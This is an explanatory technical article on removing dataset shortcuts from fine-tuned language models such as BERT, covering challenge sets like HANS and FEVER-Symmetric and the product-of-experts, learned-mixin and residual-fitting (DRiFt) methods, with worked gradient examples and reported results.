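# Product-of-experts and kernel-whitening debiasing of fine-tuned language models

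## Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models and how they are measured

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same five words. A language model that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise gets this pair wrong. It can still score well on an ordinary test, because pairs with high word overlap in the usual training data are mostly examples of entailment.

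Word overlap is a shortcut here, meaning a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Much of the literature calls this "dataset bias". Debiasing means training a model on data that contains shortcuts while keeping it from depending on them. Product-of-experts debiasing does this with a second model that captures the shortcut during training. Kernel whitening does it by removing correlations between the features of the model's internal representation of a sentence.

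"Bias" here is statistical and differs from social bias, which means prejudiced or stereotyped associations with groups of people. For example, the word "not" is a biased feature in some inference datasets, but it involves no prejudice against any group. A dataset can contain both kinds of bias. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that found gender, racial and religious stereotypes in crowd-written inference sentences. But a method that weakens a shortcut does not necessarily make a model fairer.

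### Fine-tuning and its loss function

Most experiments on these debiasing methods date from 2019 to 2022 and use BERT-base, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters, which is small by present standards. BERT first learns general patterns of English from a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) use a typical setup in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They place a linear classifier on top of BERT and train both for three passes through the training set. BERT turns each sentence pair into a single vector, the sentence representation, and the classifier turns that vector into one score per label.

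These scores are the logits. For K labels with logits z_1 to z_K, the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since log p_k differs from z_k only by such a constant, log-probabilities can themselves serve as logits. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with correct label y is

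L = −log p_y

The slope of this loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct label and p_k for every other label. If the logits are 2, 0 and 0 and the first label is correct, the model gives that label a probability of 0.79, the loss is 0.24, and the slope on its logit is −0.21. At a probability of 0.99, the slope shrinks to −0.01. An example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence therefore has almost no further effect on the weights, whether that confidence comes from the meaning of the sentences or from a shortcut.

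### Three tasks and their challenge sets

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. It cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on that data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data where the link between shortcut and label is broken or changed. A challenge set is a test set built so that one particular shortcut gives wrong answers.

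The two main inference datasets are SNLI, with about 549,000 training pairs based on image captions, and MNLI, with about 393,000 pairs from a wider range of genres. Both have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues found that the workers' habits made the wording of hypotheses differ by label. Entailed hypotheses tend to use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", neutral ones tend to add purposes and modifiers, and contradictions tend to contain "nobody", "never" or "no". Some of these patterns may come from the SNLI instructions, which give "There are animals outdoors" as an example hypothesis for a premise about two dogs in a field.

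The traces are strong enough that a classifier can often predict the label without the premise. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone and reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI. Always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.2% and 35.4%. The much simpler word-counting classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% and 53.9%, so the BERT figures are, if anything, low. The effect persists in newer models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the small model ELECTRA scores 61.6% on SNLI without the premise and 89.4% with it. Hypotheses written by a language model have the same problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only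 BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation data and 88% on data written by GPT-4.

The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI consist of examples on which this hypothesis-only shortcut fails. Gururangan and colleagues ran their word-counting classifier on each test set and kept the examples it got wrong. Blind guessing among three labels gives about 33% on such a subset, and the classifier that defined it scores zero by construction. The best of the three inference models they tested fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test set to 72.7% on the hard part, and from 77.0% to 64.1% on MNLI. Because the subsets are defined by one classifier's errors, they may well contain cues that it missed. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, built their own hard sets from MNLI's development data to avoid submitting predictions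 to an online evaluation system, so "MNLI hard" does not always refer to the same examples.

Detecting reliance on word overlap requires a different test, HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS targets three nested rules of thumb. The broadest is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The next is that it entails any contiguous sequence of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The narrowest is that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each rule, McCoy et al. wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a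 model's "contradiction" and "neutral" answers both count as non-entailment.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, the same as chance, because half the pairs are entailments. The overall score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on each label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for discovering shortcuts that still uses BERT-base and HANS, reports that ordinary fine-tuning gives 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the overlapping pairs where the right answer is non-entailment. In the original experiments by McCoy and colleagues, BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, as in the doctor and lawyer example. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they were about equally accurate on both labels, so their errors do not seem to come from relying on overlap.

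Results on HANS also vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, while accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. A twenty-point gain on those pairs in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a debiasing method works.

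FEVER is a dataset for fact verification: given a claim and a piece of evidence, the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Models can use the wording of the claim as a shortcut. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against a baseline of 33.3%. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims labelled "refutes", because of how annotators altered true claims to make false ones. The shortcut is stronger when the undecided cases are left out. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 79.1% from claims alone for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, against 92.2% with evidence.

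FEVER-Symmetric removes the advantage of using cues in the claim by making every claim occur with both labels. Schuster and colleagues started from an original pair, such as the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. They then wrote a second pair with the same label but opposite facts, in this case the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" with evidence that he never went. Swapping the evidence between the two claims gives two more pairs, both labeled "refutes". The set has 956 pairs and two labels, and a classifier that uses only the claim gets exactly 50% accuracy. BERT scored 86.2% on the corresponding FEVER development data and 58.3% on the symmetric pairs.

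The third task is paraphrase identification. Quora Question Pairs contains about 400,000 pairs of questions, and a model has to decide whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only about 1,000 of these pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so the data give a model little evidence that word order matters. The PAWS dataset includes pairs on which the overlap shortcut fails, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". An automatic procedure swaps the words, and five human raters judge each pair. The version based on Quora questions, PAWS-QQP, has 677 evaluation pairs.

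Chance accuracy on PAWS-QQP depends on the guessing strategy, because about 31% of its pairs are paraphrases. Random guessing gives 50%, always answering "paraphrase" gives about 31%, and always answering "not a paraphrase" gives about 69%. BERT, which scored over 90% on Quora Question Pairs, scored 33% on PAWS-QQP, about what a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Because the labels are imbalanced, a debiased model can also gain more than thirty points by over-correcting, which means avoiding the label that word overlap suggests instead of ignoring overlap.

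### Why ordinary training prefers shortcuts

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that fit the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so about one in nine of the pairs counted is a counterexample. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can account for those 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

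LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse mathematically why a few counterexamples may not be enough. Their inputs are strings of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The true label is −x_1·x_2, which is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, and neither number alone is informative. The third number, x_3, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and the opposite label in the rest. A two-layer network learns from small batches of this data by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-label form of cross-entropy.

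Learning then goes through two main phases. In the first, the network's weights on x_3 grow exponentially fast, ahead of the others, because the shortcut is informative on its own. The network soon classifies the majority of examples, those where the shortcut holds, correctly and by a wide margin. In the second phase, the slopes for these examples are close to zero, as in the 0.99 case above, so learning slows down while the weights for the true rule are still small. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on those that contradict it. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

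The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. The evidence for a fixed share of counterexamples, which is closer to the situation in MNLI, is preliminary but more hopeful. It suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, though it does not forget the shortcut. BERT is also a transformer, and much deeper than the network in the proof. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared small transformers with plain networks on artificial data and found that the transformers were more biased towards simple features and worse at learning complex ones that predict the label well. The two kinds of network differed in size and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

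Neither study involves pretraining, and BERT already encodes a good deal of grammar before it is fine-tuned on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues cite tests in which it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. They conclude that BERT fails on HANS largely because the training data do too little to encourage the use of this grammatical information. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT did very well on HANS. This fix requires knowing the shortcut and being able to write counterexamples in bulk. It also transfers unevenly. When the added pairs left out passive sentences with the label "entailment", BERT scored 0% on those.

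### Why deleting the words does not help

Removing shortcut words from the training data can change what the sentences mean. The word "not" is a cue for contradiction, but deleting it from "The shop is not open" reverses the meaning. Word overlap cannot be deleted, because it is a relation between two sentences. According to He and colleagues, the fault lies in the relation between feature and label. If b stands for the shortcut features, y for the label, p for probabilities in the training data and q for those in the test data, the features may be just as common in both, p(b) = q(b), while their link to the label changes, p(y | b) ≠ q(y | b). Gender is a different case, because for many predictions one can argue that a model should ignore it altogether.

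Removing whole examples causes similar problems. Gururangan and colleagues note that if one drops every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a new shortcut for predicting that a pair is not a contradiction. Many of the easy examples also teach something true, such as that a dog is an animal. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), which includes work on a 32-billion-parameter model, similarly argues that the aim should be to stop fine-tuning from creating new reliance on a feature, because the model may have legitimate uses for it.

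Another option is to keep every example intact and change how much each one counts in training. Schuster and colleagues tried this on FEVER with weights computed from phrase counts, giving more weight to claims whose label differs from the one their phrases usually signal. After reweighting, the share of "did not" claims with the label "refutes" fell from 83% to 35%, close to an even split among three labels. BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its accuracy on the ordinary development data fell by 1.6 points. Product-of-experts methods replace the phrase counts with the predictions of a bias-only model, an auxiliary classifier restricted to predicting the label mainly from shortcuts.

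## Multiplying by a bias-only model: the experiments of Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, debias a model in two stages. They first train a bias-only model on the shortcut features alone. They then freeze it and train the main model on the same examples, computing the loss from the two models' combined prediction. Learning the shortcut would do little to reduce this loss, because the bias-only model's prediction already reflects it. At test time they use the main model alone.

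Someone has to identify the shortcut in advance, but the bias-only model can be any classifier that outputs probabilities. If it gives label k the probability b_k and the main model gives it p_k, the combined probability is

p̂_k = p_k·b_k / (p_1·b_1 + … + p_K·b_K)

This is the same as p̂ = softmax(log p + log b). Suppose a hypothesis contains the word "never", and the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model gives contradiction 0.2, entailment 0.6 and neutral 0.2. The products are 0.16, 0.06 and 0.02, which become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08 after renormalising. If contradiction is correct, the loss is 0.41, compared with 1.61 for the main model alone, so the example influences training less. If entailment is correct, the loss is 1.39 instead of 0.51, so the example influences training more.

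### Where the product comes from

The method takes its name and formula from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). Hinton's experts are simple probabilistic models of data such as images or sentences. The combined probability of a data point d is the product of the experts' probabilities for d, divided by the sum of the same product over every possible data point.

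The more familiar way to combine models is a mixture, which averages their probabilities. A mixture cannot be sharper than the models in it, whereas in a product, a low probability from one expert can rule out an output that the others rate as likely. One expert might give a low probability to sentences whose tenses disagree, and another to sentences whose verb disagrees with its subject, so that only sentences with neither error keep a high probability. Hinton's main difficulty was computing the sum in the denominator, which runs over all possible images or sentences. For a classifier, the sum runs only over the labels (three in natural language inference), so it is trivial to compute.

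Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. They split the input x into the shortcut features x_b and everything else, x_r. They want a model of p(c | x_r), the probability of label c given x_r. Training such a model directly is usually impossible because nobody can delete a shortcut such as word overlap from the input, so the derivation starts from the full input. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label".

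p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(x_b | c, x_r)

This is Bayes' rule with x_r held fixed. The next step assumes that x_b and x_r are independent given the label, so x_r drops out of the second factor:

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(x_b | c)

Applying Bayes' rule again to p(x_b | c) gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(c | x_b) / p(c)

Training pushes the combined prediction towards p(c | x). If the bias-only model supplies p(c | x_b) / p(c), the main model can complete the product only by approximating p(c | x_r), which is the goal. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021), a later method that makes the same assumption, writes this in logarithms: log p(c | x_r) = log p(c | x) − log p(c | x_b) + C, where C depends on the dataset. In this form, debiasing subtracts the shortcut's contribution from the full prediction.

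Clark and colleagues leave out the division by p(c), the overall frequency of each label. On MNLI the labels are about equally common, so the omission has little effect. Their question-answering models choose positions in a text, and a bias-only model cannot easily learn a prior over positions. For visual question answering, they wanted to remove the prior from the model's predictions.

The omission affects predictions when some labels are more common than others. Suppose 90% of examples have label A and neither x_b nor x_r carries any information about the label. Each factor then gives A a probability of 0.9, and the renormalised product gives 0.99 instead of 0.9. Training corrects the error by moving the main model's probability for A to 0.5, which leaves the model without the prior at test time. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's follow-up paper, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias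 with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), restores the prior by adding log p(c) exactly once to each prediction, whether it comes from one model or both.

### When the shortcut is reliable only some of the time

The independence assumption is strong, and Clark and colleagues built synthetic data to see what happens when it fails. They added artificial tokens to MNLI and gave the bias-only model only the first token of the hypothesis. In the "Indicator" version, that token is "0", "1" or "2" and matches the label 80% of the time. In the "Excluder" version, it matches only 3% of the time, so it nearly rules out one label. In the out-of-distribution test sets, the added token is random. The main model was a recurrent network, an older design than BERT.

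The "Dependent" version deliberately breaks independence by adding a second token at the end of the hypothesis. The bias-only model does not receive this token. In 80% of the examples, the end token is "0" and the first token matches the label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the end token is "1" and the first token is random. The end token is part of x_r but indicates whether the first token carries any information, so x_b and x_r are not independent given the label.

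The bias-only model cannot distinguish the two groups, so it should give the suggested label a probability of about 0.79 everywhere (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3), which is far too high when the end token is "1". The main model does receive the end token, so it can reduce the training loss on those examples by giving the suggested label too little probability, which offsets the bias-only model's error in the product. If the sentences themselves contained no evidence, exact cancellation would require a probability of about 6%. They usually contain some, and Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5%, where a neutral model would average 33%. The training objective itself therefore causes the main model to over-correct once they discard the bias-only model and there is no error left to offset.

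Ordinary data could cause the same problem. For example, about half of MNLI's counterexamples to the overlap shortcut contain negations. A bias-only model that measures overlap misses these negations, but the main model can detect them and learn to cancel the bias-only prediction when they appear.

The 2020 follow-up suggests that the independence assumption matters much more for some datasets than for others. Clark and colleagues trained a small and a large network together, fitting each network's last layer to predict the label on its own before multiplying their predictions. If both networks encode the same information, the product counts it twice and fits the labels worse, so training favours features that are independent given the label. Without this constraint on the last layers, out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 68.4% to 59.1% on VQA-CP, a visual question-answering dataset, but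 only from 64.4% to 64.3% on HANS.

### The learned mixin and its entropy penalty

Clark and colleagues respond to the cancelling problem with a second method, the learned mixin. It lets the weight of the bias-only model vary from example to example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x)·log b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w·h))

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a vector trained along with the other weights. The gate g(x) cannot be negative, so it can weaken the bias-only model's influence but not reverse it. At g = 0 the bias-only model has no influence, and at g = 1 the formula is the plain product. Larger values sharpen the bias-only prediction: at g = 2, the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015.

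On the Dependent data, the gate learned the intended behaviour. Its value averaged 0.00 where the first token was random and 1.91 elsewhere. The main model gave the suggested label an average probability of 34.5%, close to neutral. Out-of-distribution accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the plain product.

The extra freedom creates a new problem. Nothing in the loss prevents the main model from learning the shortcut itself and setting the gate to zero everywhere, which is just ordinary training. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on real data and added a penalty to the loss:

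R = β·H(softmax(g(x)·log b)), with H(z) = −Σ z_k·log z_k

H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. With bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, H falls from 1.10 at g = 0 to 0.64 at g = 1 and 0.16 at g = 2, so the penalty pushes the gate upwards. This happens whether or not the bias-only prediction is correct, and only the ordinary loss counteracts this. A large β can therefore itself cause over-correction. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used the test data to choose values of β, which ranged from 0.005 to 2.

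### Results on nine test settings

For comparison, Clark and colleagues also trained the main model without combining its predictions with the bias-only model's. They instead multiplied each example's loss by 1 − b_y, where b_y is the bias-only probability of the correct label (“reweighting” in the table). Each cell gives the out-of-distribution score in per cent, with the in-distribution score in brackets where they measured one. The scores are accuracies, except for F1 (the word overlap between predicted and correct answers) on Adversarial SQuAD and exact matches on TriviaQA-CP.

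| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product | Learned mixin | Learned mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 69.4 (86.5) | 75.4 (82.7) | 76.3 (81.3) | 76.3 (81.4) | 76.8 (77.7) |
| Excluder | 68.1 (83.6) | 70.4 (83.3) | 77.3 (80.4) | 77.8 (78.9) | 77.9 (78.6) |
| Dependent | 63.2 (87.9) | 69.8 (85.5) | 71.9 (85.0) | 75.8 (77.7) | 75.8 (76.7) |
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
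| HANS, recurrent network | 50.6 (78.7) | 52.9 (77.0) | 53.7 (76.6) | 51.7 (78.1) | 53.4 (74.5) |
| HANS, BERT | 62.4 (84.2) | 69.2 (83.5) | 67.9 (83.0) | 64.0 (84.3) | 66.2 (84.0) |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 (80.6) | 41.6 (80.6) | 47.2 (78.6) | 42.3 (80.4) | 51.8 (75.9) |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | 41.2 (59.3) | 40.1 (59.2) | 44.4 (60.0) | 41.2 (61.6) | 47.8 (57.7) |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.7 (55.3) | 40.0 (55.4) | 40.6 (55.2) | 41.3 (56.1) | 44.4 (54.8) |

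On the synthetic data, the best methods come close to the 78.9% that the same network reaches when the added tokens are random during training. Reweighting does badly on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights are nearly equal. The product still works because it uses the bias-only model's whole prediction, including which label the token rules out.

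People still confuse the two methods. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, credits the 2019 method but does not multiply the two models' probabilities. The paper divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's highest probability, whether or not the label with that probability is correct. This also down-weights examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong, which are the counterexamples a debiased model most needs. Accuracy on SNLI stayed at about 89%, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Because the paper did not train with a product of experts, these results are not evidence for or against that method.

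### Visual questions

The largest gain is on VQA-CP, which rearranges an existing visual question-answering dataset so that answers relate to question types differently in the training and test data. For questions starting with "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. The bias-only model receives only the question type, one of 65 categories based on the first few words. The plain product gains less than one point over ordinary training, while the learned mixin gains more than nine.

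The gate responds to the input here, and its value correlates at 0.77 with the expected accuracy of the bias-only model. For questions of the type "Is this a", the usual answer is "no". The gate was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where "no" was correct, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" was not a sensible reply.

The gain is less impressive given how the test set works. Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that answers common in VQA-CP's training data tend to be rare in its test data, and vice versa, so a model can score well by avoiding the usual answer. They drew answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question, and got 83% on yes/no questions without using the images, compared with 73% for the learned mixin.

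*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports a breakdown by question type that suggests the same thing. The learned mixin raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.3% to 72.8%, but lowered it from 46.1% to 45.6% on questions with more open answers. Adding the entropy penalty raised accuracy on the open questions to 47.0%, though most of the penalty's extra gain came from questions about numbers. Much of the twelve-point improvement may therefore be over-correction that raises accuracy on this particular test.

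Clark and colleagues report no in-distribution score for this task. For models trained and tested on VQA v2, a version with more balanced answers, Niu and colleagues list accuracies of 63.5% for the ordinary model, 63.3% for the learned mixin and 56.4% with the penalty. The penalty lowers accuracy on yes/no questions from 81.2% to 65.1%, which they attribute to over-correction. They also argue that discarding the question-only model loses useful information, since "what color" properly narrows the answer to colours. The learned mixin with the penalty still became a common starting point. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) raised its accuracy on VQA-CP from 52.5% to 61.7% by adding synthetic training examples.

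### Word overlap

For HANS, the bias-only model is a linear classifier with five features. Two record whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words appear in the premise. A third gives the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise, and the last two measure how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning, on average and at the extreme. Clark and colleagues made the model assign equal probability to "neutral" and "contradiction", so that it only separates entailment from non-entailment. They also balanced entailment and non-entailment in its training data to keep it from learning a class prior.

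With BERT as the main model, plain reweighting scores 69.2% and the product scores 67.9%. Both figures are averages of eight runs with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Their lead over ordinary training, which scores 62.4%, is less likely to be due to chance.

Averaged over the three HANS rules, the product raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs from 26% to 71% but lowered its accuracy on entailment pairs from 98% to 65%. Much of the gain came from BERT answering "entailment" less often.

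For the broadest rule, which covers any hypothesis made up of the premise's words, accuracy rose from 49% to 81% on non-entailments but fell from 96% to 54% on entailments, so the average of the two dropped from 73% to 68%. The average rose from 54% to 66% on contiguous sequences and from 61% to 70% on complete grammatical units. The learned mixin kept almost all of BERT's accuracy on entailments but raised accuracy on non-entailments only to 30%, or 36% with the penalty.

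The product raised the recurrent network's overall accuracy by about three points. Accuracy rose from 3% to 32% on non-entailments but fell by 23 points on entailments. BERT gained more, probably because of the grammar it had already learned in pretraining.

### Questions about a passage

Adversarial SQuAD tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage that contains an added distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The bias-only model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words, and assigns that score to every word in the sentence. The stronger version, shown in the table, ignores pronouns and numbers because the distractors never repeat those from the question, so it relies on knowledge of how the test was made. This adjustment raised the product's score from 44.4 to 47.2 and that of the learned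 mixin with the penalty from 48.3 to 51.8.

Without the penalty, the gate collapsed to an average of 0.13 on this task, and the learned mixin scored no better than ordinary training. With the penalty, the gate rose to 5.16 and F1 improved by nine points, but F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by almost five points.

Clark and colleagues built TriviaQA-CP by removing all questions about locations, or all questions about people, from the training data and testing on the removed type. The shortcut is the type of entity, since a model that never saw a person as the answer in training may learn to avoid people's names. The bias-only model uses the output of an automatic tagger that marks names of people, places and organisations. With the penalty, the main model gained 6.5 points on locations and 4.7 on people, and lost at most 1.5 points in-distribution. Clark and colleagues suggest that the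 main model has trouble telling people from organisations and other named entities, so it may not have learned a strong preference against people.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found a much larger gap between the two methods in an independent comparison, *Look at the First Sentence*. They trained BERT on SQuAD questions whose answers all lie in the first sentence of the passage. This model scored 37.5 F1 on the full development set, compared with 85.1 after training on an equal number of random questions. The product raised the score to 42.2. The learned mixin raised it to 81.6, with an average gate of 7.42, and did not need the penalty.

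The scale of the bias-only scores probably explains the difference. The first sentence contains every answer in the training data, but Ko and colleagues set the log-score to 1 for its words and 0 for all others, which favours it by a factor of only about 2.7. A gate of 7.42 increases that factor to roughly 1,700. Here the gate mainly corrects for a bias-only model that gives the shortcut too little weight, rather than switching that model off where it is unreliable. On the full SQuAD training set, where answers occur throughout the passage, neither method changed the score by more than 0.3 points.

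### The loss of training examples

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their method effectively shrinks the training set, because the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already gets right. They would prefer to make the main model solve these examples without the shortcut, but they suspect that this requires control over how the model works internally.

The problem gets worse as the bias-only model gets more examples right. In their 2020 follow-up, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer tried the two-stage method with bias-only models strong enough to do well on the task. The main model always performed poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because it learned to avoid valid strategies along with the shortcuts. On MNLI, even using a bias-only model that sees just the hypothesis lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.3% to 76.9%, while raising accuracy on hard examples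 from 75.6% to 79.8%. Some of that drop is the intended loss of the shortcut, and the experiment does not separate it from the effect of having fewer useful examples.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, examined whether an ordinary model uses shortcuts to solve the examples that debiasing down-weights. They took the examples that both an ordinary BERT and a bias-only model classified correctly, removed one word at a time, recorded how much the correct label's logit changed in each model, and compared the two patterns. Two annotators judged 1,000 examples by hand, and their judgments largely agreed with this measure.

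On MNLI, the two models relied on clearly different words in about 32% of these examples. On FEVER, the share was between a third and a half, depending on the bias-only model. In one case, the bias-only model relied mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data. But they acknowledge that BERT may be using another shortcut in some of them, and they did not retrain a model with those examples at full weight to see whether it improved. *Guide the Learner* (2023) builds on their finding by making the training loss depend on which words the two models use as well as on their predictions.

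## Fitting the residual: how the bias-only model changes each training step

He and colleagues developed the plain product at the same time as Clark and colleagues, but started from residuals, the errors that a first model leaves for a second one to fit. Their method is DRiFt, short for "debias by residual fitting". It has the same two training stages, but it adds logits instead of multiplying probabilities. If the frozen bias-only model has logits s_1 to s_K and the main model has logits z_1 to z_K, the combined prediction is

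p̂_k = exp(z_k + s_k) / (exp(z_1 + s_1) + … + exp(z_K + s_K))

Because exp(z_k + s_k) equals exp(z_k)·exp(s_k), taking the softmax of the summed scores gives the renormalised product of the two models' probabilities. DRiFt has no gate, so it gives the bias-only model the same weight on every example.

### The gradient on one example

For an example with correct label y, the loss is

L = −log p̂_y = −(z_y + s_y) + log(exp(z_1 + s_1) + … + exp(z_K + s_K))

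The bias-only logits are constants, so the derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is p̂_k − 1 for the correct label and p̂_k for every other label. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the main model's probability p_k in place of p̂_k.

If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, then p̂_y = 1, every slope is zero, and the example contributes nothing to the main model's update. The bias-only model cancels out of the formula when it gives every label the same probability, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

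Most examples fall in between. Suppose the bias-only model gives entailment 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives all three labels equal probability. The combined probabilities are then 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is 0.11, compared with 1.10 in ordinary training, and the slope of the loss with respect to the entailment logit shrinks from −0.67 to −0.10. If the correct label is neutral, the loss rises from 1.10 to 3.00, and the slope grows from +0.33 to +0.90. Training moves a logit opposite to its slope, so the first case raises the entailment logit slightly and the second lowers it a lot.

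Suppose that 90% of the pairs with this shortcut really are entailments. In ordinary training, the average slope on the entailment logit is 0.9 × (−0.67) + 0.1 × 0.33 = −0.57, so the main model learns to associate the shortcut with entailment. With the product, the average slope is 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0, and learning the shortcut would not lower the average loss. If the main model had already learned the shortcut and also gave entailment a probability of 0.90, the combined probability would be 0.994. The average slope would then be +0.09, which pushes the entailment logit back down, and the average loss would be 0.58 instead of 0.39. These effects of the product depend on the bias-only model's probability of 0.90 matching the actual share of entailments.

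He and colleagues get the same result by splitting the loss into parts. If b_k is the bias-only model's probability for label k, the loss is the ordinary −log p_y, plus log(p_1·b_1 + … + p_K·b_K), plus a constant. The second term is large when both models give the same label high probability. Its slope with respect to z_k is p̂_k − p_k, which does not depend on the correct label. In the example, this slope is +0.57 for entailment, which exactly cancels the average slope of −0.57 from ordinary training.

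With two labels, each model needs only one logit. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show what happens when the bias-only model is confidently wrong. Let m be the main model's logit for the correct label and w the bias-only model's. The slope of the loss with respect to m is σ(m + w) − 1, where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so the bias-only model shifts the point at which learning stops. At m = 5, the main model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.993, and the ordinary slope is only −0.007. If w = −5, the slope is −0.5, and the example continues to train the main model. Multiplying the loss by 1 − b_y, the reweighting method that Clark and colleagues used for comparison, cannot produce this larger slope, because a weight below 1 can only shrink the ordinary one.

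The main model therefore learns to predict roughly as if the labels were equally common among all pairs that share a shortcut. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result, that minimising its own corrected-logit loss is equivalent to maximising accuracy averaged over groups of examples, with each group counting equally.

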